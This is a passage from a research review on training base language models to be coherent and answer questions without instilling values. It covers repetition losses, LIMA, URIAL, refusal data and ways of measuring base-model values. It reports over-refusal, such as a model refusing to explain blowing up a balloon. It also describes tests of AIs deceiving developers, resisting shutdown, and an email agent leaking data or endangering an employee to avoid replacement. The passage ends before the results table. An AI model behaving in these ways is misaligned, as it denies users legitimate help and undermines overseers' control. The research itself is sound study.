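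FOCUS addresses the entry into loops. It trains the pruned model to match the probabilities of the original, but changes the weight of each token $v$:

$$\sum_v w(v)\, q(v) \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad w(v) = q(v)^\beta + (1-q(v))^\gamma$$

where $q$ is the original model and $p$ the pruned one. The aim is to keep the pruned model from giving probability to tokens that the original considered very unlikely.

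RePAIR works on the point where the loop starts. The researchers take a looping output from the pruned model, cut it just before the loop and have the original model write a different continuation. The loss for each pair is

$$\max(0,\ m + \ell^+ - \ell^-)$$

Here $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average losses per token on the good and looping continuations, and $m$ is the required margin. Once the good continuation's loss is lower by $m$, the pair no longer affects training.

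After ordinary distillation, a pruned Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7.3% of outputs under nucleus sampling. Adding unlikelihood training or DITTO reduced this to about 5%, RePAIR to 2.2%, and FOCUS with RePAIR to 0.57%. About 4,000 pairs worked as well as the full set of 12,000. RePAIR reduced repetition slightly more than DPO, which compares whole responses.

Reducing loops again did not always improve the text. When another language model compared outputs from FOCUS with those from ordinary distillation, each won 40% of the time. FOCUS combined with RePAIR did somewhat better. Neither loss refers to opinions, but both use the unpruned model as a teacher. This helps if the goal is to preserve the original model's values, but a developer who has only an incoherent base model has no coherent version to copy.

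### Two hundred examples, and preference pairs that failed

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) had to deal with repetition after a more drastic change. They converted Qwen3.8-27B from a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens to reading and writing single bytes. By a loose measure, 46% of the converted model's answers contained repetition. A stricter count of loops and repeated sentences gave 4% to 6%. The usual penalties on tokens that have already appeared were useless, because nearly every common byte appears within a few steps.

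SFT on 200 clean long examples cut the share of repetitive outputs on one long Chinese task from 20% to 0%. In a separate test, 513 Chinese examples reduced repetition on English inputs from two outputs in ten to one in ten. Preference training with 169 or 218 pairs failed. After training with 218 pairs, the model ranked the chosen answer first only 37.5% of the time, and repetition increased.

The tests used few outputs. Zhang and colleagues had tested the original model on the same Chinese task, and two of its ten outputs contained repetition. If the true rate were still 20% after training, ten outputs would contain no repetition about 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repetition "has not been cured".

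Larger preference runs worked better but damaged the model in other ways. The researchers sampled 61,600 responses from the byte model and selected 4,460 pairs. Training on these pairs with DPO reduced the share of faulty responses from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. When they first fine-tuned the model on clean responses and then ran DPO on 7,004 pairs, accuracy recovered to 92.7%.

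Another round of training reduced faulty responses to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning before it answered. In 211 of 252 answers, the reasoning was shorter than 60 characters. The shortest clean responses were selected for the training pairs, so training rewarded brevity as well as the absence of repetition.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that chosen and rejected answers should differ only in the fault being corrected. They changed the selection so that the chosen answer has at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, in the same language, and a similar total length.

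The same rule matters for values. If answers supporting a policy happened to loop more often than answers opposing it, pairs selected only for repetition would also teach the model to oppose the policy. Matching the two answers in each pair for stance would prevent this. The byte model's pairs would not have satisfied the rule, because the chosen answers also had to score well on a style guide.

The source of the clean examples matters too. In earlier pilot tests, Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on its own current outputs didn't reduce its accuracy, while four recipes using text from other sources lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points. A model's own clean outputs also suit coherence-only training, as long as the selection doesn't favor one side.

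### Rewarding a model for being sure

Some rewards need no teacher, reference text or preference label. For example, a developer can reward a model for low entropy or for responses to which the model assigns high probability.

Suppose the reward for a response $x$ is its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $p_0$, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to that copy. The best possible solution is

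$$\pi(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

This is the sharpened distribution that power sampling aims for. With $\beta = 1/3$, the exponent is 4, the value Karan and Du used. Ideal training with this reward would therefore build the effects of power sampling into the model's parameters. It should help on problems the model can already solve often but, like power sampling, tend to cause repetition on harder ones.

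A reward for average confidence would rank a loop above good prose, because models can be far more confident in loops than in human text, as Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2. A reward for low entropy would have the same problem, since Yu and colleagues found that a teacher's entropy fell as a loop continued. Rewarding a response's total log-probability would also favor short answers, as sharpening does. If the reward comes from the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, and nothing constrains the training, the model can grow more confident until it gives a single answer to each prompt.

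Jelassi and colleagues similarly criticize such rewards for reinforcing what is already probable without necessarily widening the range of good outputs. This also affects values, because a stance that depends on a single word would shift further towards the majority answer, as it does at a low temperature. The model's expressed stance becomes stronger even though the training adds no outside opinion.

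### Which methods could leave values alone?

The most neutral signals penalize loops in the model's own text or in artificially repeated sentences, and they mainly restore the lowest level of coherence. To keep a model on its subject or task, researchers have relied on teachers, reference texts or chosen answers, all of which introduce some judgment about what good text is. Even a neutral penalty changes parameters that also affect the model's opinions, so only measuring the model's values could show that they stayed the same.

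None of these papers compares a model's stances, refusals or priorities before and after training. Lee and colleagues come closest with a test on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. RePAIR improved the score, but that is weak evidence of the model's position on questions of value.

| Method | Effect on coherence | How values could enter |
|---|---|---|
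| Unlikelihood training | Far fewer loops, but text may leave the subject | Human text used alongside the penalty |
| DITTO | Fewer loops | Human text used alongside the penalty |
| SequenceMatch | Closer to human text overall, and corrects some errors in arithmetic | Web pages used as the target |
| On-policy distillation | Can increase loops and prevent stopping, though repaired versions do better on mathematics | The teacher's probability for every token |
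| Energy-based fine-tuning | Better on short programming and translation tasks, with little evidence on loops | Reference continuations |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | Far fewer loops in pruned models | The unpruned model's probabilities and continuations |
| SFT on clean long examples | No repetition in one small test | Content and selection of the examples |
| Preference pairs against repetition | Fewer loops with thousands of pairs, but weaker reasoning | Any other difference between chosen and rejected answers |
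| Confidence or entropy rewards | Likely to help on problems the model can often solve, but may encourage loops | Strengthening of stances the model already favors |

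## Can a model learn to answer questions without being taught values?

Even after a base model stops looping, it may respond to a request for a recipe by requesting another recipe. Developers usually teach a model to answer by training it on examples of a polite, helpful and cautious assistant, so the examples convey values as well as a format. Since 2023, researchers have cut these examples down, in one case to none, and the models still answered questions. This suggests that models mostly learn how to answer during pretraining. It is less clear whether they can start answering without also taking on an assistant's values, because few of the experiments tested for that.

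### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Of these examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. They added a special token to mark the end of each turn.

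Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its response at least as good in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although none of its training examples was a dialogue. But the sampling settings penalized repeated tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 1,000 examples alone would have stopped loops.

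The training examples included a consistent tone and some refusals, as well as a format. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own answers in a uniform tone that suited a helpful assistant. They dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and avoided the sarcasm popular on Reddit. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered these with partial or full refusals and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The researchers did not report a version trained without the 13 refusals, so the effect of those refusals is unknown.

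### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token to see what tuning changes. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three.

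The base model would mostly have chosen the same tokens for the facts in an answer. The changed tokens were often stylistic, such as "Here" or "Thank", but they also included "cannot", "sorry" and "However", which begin refusals and warnings. The differences were largest early in the response.

The method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues text that the assistant has written. Once a response begins with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the base model can easily predict the rest of the refusal. The decision to refuse may depend on one or two tokens, which have little effect on a count that weights every token equally.

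Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behavior without any training. Their prompt, called URIAL, places a short description of the assistant and three fixed examples before the user's question, using 1,011 tokens. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5:

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple template | 3.05 | 3.83 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 4.33 | 1.97 |
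| Base model, examples chosen to resemble the question | 3.98 | 4.52 | 2.17 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.29 |
| Chat model | 4.10 | 4.83 | 5.00 |

On Mistral 7B, a stronger base model, URIAL averaged 4.63 across the six qualities Lin and colleagues measured, compared with 4.44 for the official instruction-tuned version.

The table also gives a rough way to separate format from norms. Plain examples closed half of the gap in clarity between the base model and the chat model, but only about an eighth of the gap in safety. URIAL closed most of both gaps. Its description instructs the model to be honest and harmless and allows it to decline controversial topics. In one of its three examples, the response to a question about torturing a friend who stole money offers sympathy, ethical objections and other suggestions.

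The description may matter more than the example. Lin and colleagues also tested a version of URIAL on Llama 2 70B that kept the description and only one example, about renewable energy. The safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88, even though the prompt contained no example of a refusal. The base model could already follow a norm like this, but it seldom did until the prompt stated it.

### Training on answers without questions

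In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the prompts from LIMA's examples and trained a model only on the responses, so the training didn't show which response belongs to which question. They then gave the model ordinary instructions and used a language model to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the full prompt-response pairs. If the two models were equally good, each would win 50% of the comparisons.

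After this response tuning, Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of its comparisons, while the base model won 2.4% without it. OLMo-7B-Feb2024 rose from 4.7% to 43.7%. The OLMo result matters because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Llama 2's pretraining data contained any. Both tests used greedy decoding, so any repetitive loops would have counted against the models.

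Two simpler explanations failed. The chat template contains the words "user" and "assistant", which might tell the model what to do, but replacing them with "A" and "B" only lowered Llama's win rate to 41.8%. Some responses begin by restating the question, which could teach the model to connect questions with answers. After Hewitt and colleagues rewrote the 99 such responses among LIMA's 1,030, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

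They also tested the base models directly. For an instruction $x$ with response $y$, and a response $y'$ that belongs to some other instruction, they checked how often

$$p(y \mid x) > p(y' \mid x)$$

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the Llama base model and 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model can match answers to questions at least as well as the tuned one. It fails to answer because it assigns a higher probability to some other kind of text, such as another question, than to any answer. Response tuning makes answers in general more likely, and the model then produces the right one because it already assigned that answer a higher probability than other answers.

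*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports the same result for newer models. Human raters accepted 5% of responses from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. They accepted 97% after response tuning, which trained the model on 52,000 answers written by GPT-4 without the prompts, and 99% after training on prompt-answer pairs. The pairs mattered more for detailed instructions. On a test that breaks prompts into separate requirements, the base model met 36% of them, the response-tuned model 69% and the model trained on pairs 77%.

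### Poems, sums and chess games

Response tuning still shows the model what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on a single narrow task whose outputs would be bad answers to most questions. They tested these models on general instructions, again in comparison with a model trained on LIMA:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B wins | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
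| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems replied in ordinary prose that the names mostly come from geographical features or early settlers. The model trained on chess games answered the same question with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this model may have learned to begin every response with a chess opening because openings are so predictable.

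The training contained no general answers, so the models must have drawn on pretraining for those. The narrow task seems only to have shifted them from continuing a prompt towards responding to it. But the models also picked up some patterns from the training data. For example, those trained on mathematics examples ending with four hash marks and a number tended to end other answers that way too.

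### Three rules written by hand

Hewitt and colleagues finally dropped training altogether. They multiplied the probabilities of the base model Llama 2 7B by factors that they had set by hand:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{v} p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\, e^{r(v,x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $w$ is a possible next token and $r(w,x)$ is the score that the rules give it. A score of 1 multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. There are three rules:

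1. Raise the score of the end-of-text token by 0.06 for every token already written. This multiplies its probability by 20 after 50 tokens and by about 400 after 100.
2. Change the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. "I" gets −5, "We" −3 and "should" −6. Symbols from the chat template get −4, while exclamation marks, line breaks and the marks that begin lists and headings get +1.
3. Subtract 1.5 from every token already used, which cuts its probability to about a fifth.

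With all three rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the same model won after the best single-task training. It won 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so everything specific to the question must come from the base model.

Even with a win rate of 24.4%, many of the model's answers were poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers and call only one, on the rules of kickball, really good. When asked about the names of the states, the model wrote coherently about the country's population and early settlers but left out the names.

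The second rule also has normative content. Hewitt and colleagues lowered the probability of "I", "We" and "should" because the base model used them when it wrongly refused requests, and they raised the probability of the exclamation mark to make responses more positive. A model that can hardly write "should" will phrase moral and political answers differently. Without this rule, only the rules for stopping and avoiding repetition remain, and the model still won 16.3% of comparisons. That version comes close to coherence-only training, except that it changes no parameters. It is a weak assistant, but it shows that a model can answer some questions without examples of how an assistant behaves.

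### Harmful and contested requests

Hewitt and colleagues did not test their models on harmful requests, but they warn that a model trained for one narrow task may follow any instruction, so developers should run the same safety tests on it as on a general chatbot.

An and colleagues did run such tests. They took 1,000 responses from LIMA, mixed in up to 500 refusals that explain their reasons, and trained Llama 3.1 8B either with or without the matching prompts. They then measured how often it refused harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones that resemble them:

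| Refusals added | Harmful refused, trained with prompts | Harmful refused, responses only | Harmless refused, trained with prompts | Harmless refused, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 38% | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 72% | 56% | 12% | 23% |
| 200 | 80% | 72% | 14% | 25% |
| 500 | 77% | 85% | 13% | 29% |

In the responses-only version, the added examples contained no harmful requests, yet the model learned to refuse most of them. It must already have been able to tell, to some degree, which requests people consider harmful, and the added examples taught it to refuse them. The same experiment worked less well with Mistral 7B, where refusals rose from 24% to 60% with 100 added examples, then fell to 41% with 500.

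The 38% in the first row is surprising for a model trained without added refusals. Some of it could come from the few refusals already in LIMA. The judge also had to label a response as a refusal if it made no attempt to provide what the user asked for, so off-topic replies could count as refusals and make a less coherent model appear more cautious.

The wording of refusals affects what a model learns from them. *Refuse without Refusal* split 256 refusals into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that follows. Each version of the training set combined one form of these refusals with the same 1,024 ordinary examples. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on both parts, it complied with 2% of harmful requests on each of two tests. However, it complied with only about 40% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, and refused, for example, to explain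 how to blow up a balloon. When it was trained on the reasons alone, it complied with 71% and 60% of the harmless requests on two tests, and still with only 2% and 6% of the harmful ones.

The reason given for a refusal expresses the norm, while the stock phrase is closer to a format. In this case the phrase did more than the reason to make the model refuse indiscriminately, so a trainer can't assume that a fixed phrase is neutral just because it expresses no opinion. A plain informative answer can also involve a choice about values, as in LIMA's response on non-ethical reasons for being vegetarian.

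A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments measured whether a model came to favor one side on contested questions such as immigration or abortion. Helpfulness scores and win rates can't show this, because an answer favoring either side could be clear and complete. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data shifts a model's stances, so a small dataset may too.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

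Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes the example answers in a different way. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on mathematics, programming and logic problems with no supervised fine-tuning first. The training gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

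The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the model's answers to the same question with each other. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and response $i$ with reward $r_i$ received the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 use the right tags, each correct response scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whatever else the responses contain.

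The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. It could keep to a goal over thousands of tokens, the most demanding level of coherence, even though its post-training included no demonstrations.

Some easier kinds of coherence did not improve as much. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one response. Neither reward discouraged this, because a correct answer earned the same score in any mixture of languages. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made responses more readable but slightly lowered performance.

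R1-Zero was also weak at following other instructions. On IFEval, which checks explicit requirements such as format, it scored 46.6%. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and trained it on thousands of conversational examples. The new model scored 71.7% on IFEval, but its AIME accuracy was only 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised AIME accuracy to 74.0% and left the IFEval score almost unchanged, at 72.0%. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages and reached 83.3% on IFEval and 79.8% on AIME.

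R1-Zero was still exposed to some examples of assistant behavior. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Every training prompt also described a conversation in which an assistant solves a user's problem. The model may therefore have learned to act like an assistant in pretraining, and the prompt could have triggered that behavior.

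The published safety results for this family are for the finished R1, which DeepSeek also trained with a safety reward based on 106,000 labeled prompts, so they don't show how R1-Zero responds to harmful requests. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, comparable to a 2024 version of GPT-4o. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 84.7% of R1's responses to one set of harmful requests were safe, compared with only 62.8% of its responses to prompts designed to get around refusals. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base.

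These results suggest that reasoning training may not be neutral. Jiang and colleagues also compared Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long written reasoning. In 350 pairs of responses selected with a safety filter, GPT-4o judged the original safer in 45.7% and the reasoning version safer in 32.3%. The reasoning version learned by imitation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards. In another test, forcing R1 models to skip their reasoning made their responses safer. A model's refusals can therefore change with the format of its answer even if its parameters stay the same.

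### Does post-training add skill?

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that performance keeps rising with more training. They argue that if the model already had the skill, a few examples should bring it out completely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute this objection to Raghavendra and colleagues and to Lambert, and reply that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to test.

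In 2025, Chen and colleagues defined knowledge as superficial if a developer could bring it out by retraining only the network's output layer. They found that this was not enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to restrict the idea to one layer, and that other small changes work much better.

Their own definition uses the length of computer programs. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity is

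$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. These contained a prompt, a few compressed training examples, or a small set of added parameters.

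The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little more. The short program produced most of the gain, but the last few points may need far more information, so both the hypothesis and the critics' observation can be true.

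Post-training did add measurable skill. The best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach on the mathematics problems was 58.4% with the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 82.8% with the post-trained version. Post-training also made good performance much easier to reach. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on these problems, while the post-trained version improved little beyond 10,000 bits. But the post-training data included training examples for this test, which could explain part of the gain.

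*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the early token counts suggested. The token-replacement experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* supports this view, because the base model's top token choices could not fully replace the trained model's.

### Why a small change can still carry values

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following. They say "adapting" a model to a task instead of "aligning" it, to avoid confusion with AI safety work. Their definition can still help with the question of values because it shows how little information a value requires.

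Suppose a base model can argue for, argue against or stay neutral on each of the 11 topics in Bhatia and colleagues' test, depending on the prompt. Choosing one of three positions takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, so choosing one for all 11 topics takes about 17 bits. The program used to teach Olmo 3 to solve school mathematics problems was 250 times longer. A dataset of 1,000 examples, or even a single sentence in a prompt, can easily hold enough information to specify a political stance on every topic.

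Even if the superficial alignment hypothesis is entirely right about skills, post-training could therefore still determine which values a model expresses. The model learns arguments for every side during pretraining, and a few bits of information are enough to select among them.

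## What values does a base model express before post-training?

A base model can continue one prompt as a sermon and the next as a forum argument, so it doesn't hold one set of values the way an assistant appears to. But it still makes some answers more probable than others, and coherence-only training would have to preserve those leanings. These leanings are hard to measure because a base model often doesn't give an answer that can be scored. Even so, experiments have traced several differences between finished models to the text they were trained on before post-training.

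### The answers that go missing

A base model asked whether a country should close its borders may write a survey, a news report or a thread in which several people disagree. A small change in the question's wording can make a different kind of document more likely.

The values a base model expresses also depend on the character named in the prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular character to play. Misaligned behavior here means acts such as an AI deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A figure for a base model's values is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt used to produce it.

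Discarding the incoherent replies and scoring the rest can misrepresent the values a base model expresses. Suppose a base model writes 100 replies to the question about borders, half as essays and half as forum posts. The essays are usually coherent and mostly oppose closing the borders, while the forum posts are usually incoherent and mostly support it.

| Style of reply | Replies | Coherent replies | Coherent replies in support | Replies in support if all were coherent |
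|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 50 | 40 | 8 | 10 |
| Forum post | 50 | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 16 (32%) | 50 (50%) |

Scoring only the coherent replies gives 32% support. If training made every reply coherent without changing the views usually expressed in essays and forum posts, support would rise to 50%. A before-and-after comparison would then show a shift of 18 percentage points, even though training had changed no opinion.

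Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, as Debevc and colleagues did, also avoids this problem. Tice and colleagues ask two-option questions and average the results over eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with the options in both orders). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) also compares probabilities, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

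This way every question counts, but a choice between two options leaves no room for neutrality. The model must also be familiar with the format, so Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training. The preferred option can also be one the model is very unlikely to write. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.2% and "B" 0.1%, it prefers A by two to one, but 99.7% of the time it would write something else.

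### Moral judgments without human labels

Asking a base model directly may also understate what it has learned about morality. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried an indirect method called internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. "Coherence" here means agreement among a set of judgments, not connected text.

The method starts with a list of unlabeled claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. It then searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

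$$\text{score} = \alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled claims}) \;-\; \text{contradictions}$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $p$ is the base model's probability for that label. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards labels that predict one another. If lying to a friend and stealing from a neighbor are already labeled wrong, the model will probably give the label "wrong" a higher probability for cheating a customer. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A.

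No computer can try every combination of labels for 2,000 claims, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels, then proposes one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday moral judgments from the Norm Bank dataset, each model's ICM labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time, more often than its chat version's answers did. When asked directly, the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored barely above chance.

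The gains varied with the type of moral question. With Mistral 7B, accuracy on commonsense judgments rose from 67% to 96%. On questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, a test of utilitarian reasoning, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

Another test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to produce claims such as that women have the right to equal pay. Base models gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%. The developers' post-training therefore removed less than a fifth of the errors. But all the models made far fewer errors when the statements said that people "should have" a right, so some errors may concern whether countries respect a right rather than whether people deserve it.

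These results are good evidence that base models contain much moral judgment that direct questions don't bring out, but they are weak evidence about motivation. A model can know which acts people condemn without being motivated to avoid them, and a base model that labels theft as wrong can go on to write a convincing thief. An and colleagues' refusal experiments showed the same gap between recognizing harm and acting on that recognition.

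The commonsense and utilitarian questions come from a benchmark written by English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain. High accuracy on these questions therefore means that the model can reproduce those crowdworkers' judgments.

A developer can turn this kind of knowledge into a motive by rewarding it. Alizadeh and colleagues trained a reward model on ICM labels and then used it for reinforcement learning. The reward model agreed with human moral judgments 71% to 75% of the time. Although no person labeled the claims, the researchers chose to reward moral accuracy.

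### Freedom or love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found leanings closer to preferences. The study examined ten leading reward models built by further training Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models.

In one study, each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This covers all one-token answers, so neither sampling nor incoherence can distort the result. Over 54 versions of the prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing. In an earlier study of two reward models that one developer had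 trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model gave its top score to "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to "Love".

The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the pretrained models Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, before any post-training. To find out how large it was, Christian and colleagues compared the two families' instruction-tuned models over the whole vocabulary. If $p$ is a token's probability in Gemma and $q$ its probability in Llama, they score the token by

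$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps very rare tokens from dominating, and the second shows which model favors the token and by how much. A token with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama scores about 0.35. A token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a much larger ratio but scores only about 0.000003.

In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

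Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from both families on the same preference data. The difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, but models based on Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the original language model.

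One-word answers show that identical preference data can produce different values from different base models, though they reveal little about a model's position on immigration or its willingness to refuse. A developer who uses a reward model to make text more coherent may also introduce the values of the annotators and of the base model from which the reward model was trained.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

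Comparing Llama with Gemma can't show which part of pretraining caused the difference. Tice and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained them on 50 billion. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, the researchers added synthetic papers, news reports and stories in which AIs behave well or badly, which made up about 1% of the tokens.

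The test described 4,174 situations and offered one aligned and one misaligned action for each. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Some questions came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had none. These are the shares of misaligned choices by the base models, prompted to act as an AI assistant:

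| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% on textbook questions is the strongest result, because the model had not read documents written for those situations. Adding examples of good behavior worked much better than removing text about AI.

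All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

The effects of early text can change during post-training, though. Afterward, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. Their safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people, not with deception or power-seeking by AIs, so better-matched post-training might have closed more of the gap. They could train each variant only once.

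### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Developers can get such effects without repeating pretraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gets them in mid-training, using documents that discuss a model specification, which is a statement of how the developer wants a model to behave and why.

The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. One specification explained a liking for cream cheese over Brie by the value of affordable things, and another explained it by a preference for American things. One copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents about the first specification, and a second copy on documents about the other. Both then received SFT on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.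 Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

This result is a problem for coherence-only training. The cheese conversations had no apparent political content, but their effect on the model's politics depended on its earlier training data. Researchers therefore can't establish that a dataset is neutral by reading it or by testing it on a single base model.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. In a simulation, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. SFT used only single-turn conversations, with no tools and no hidden threat of replacement. Average rates of harmful action were:

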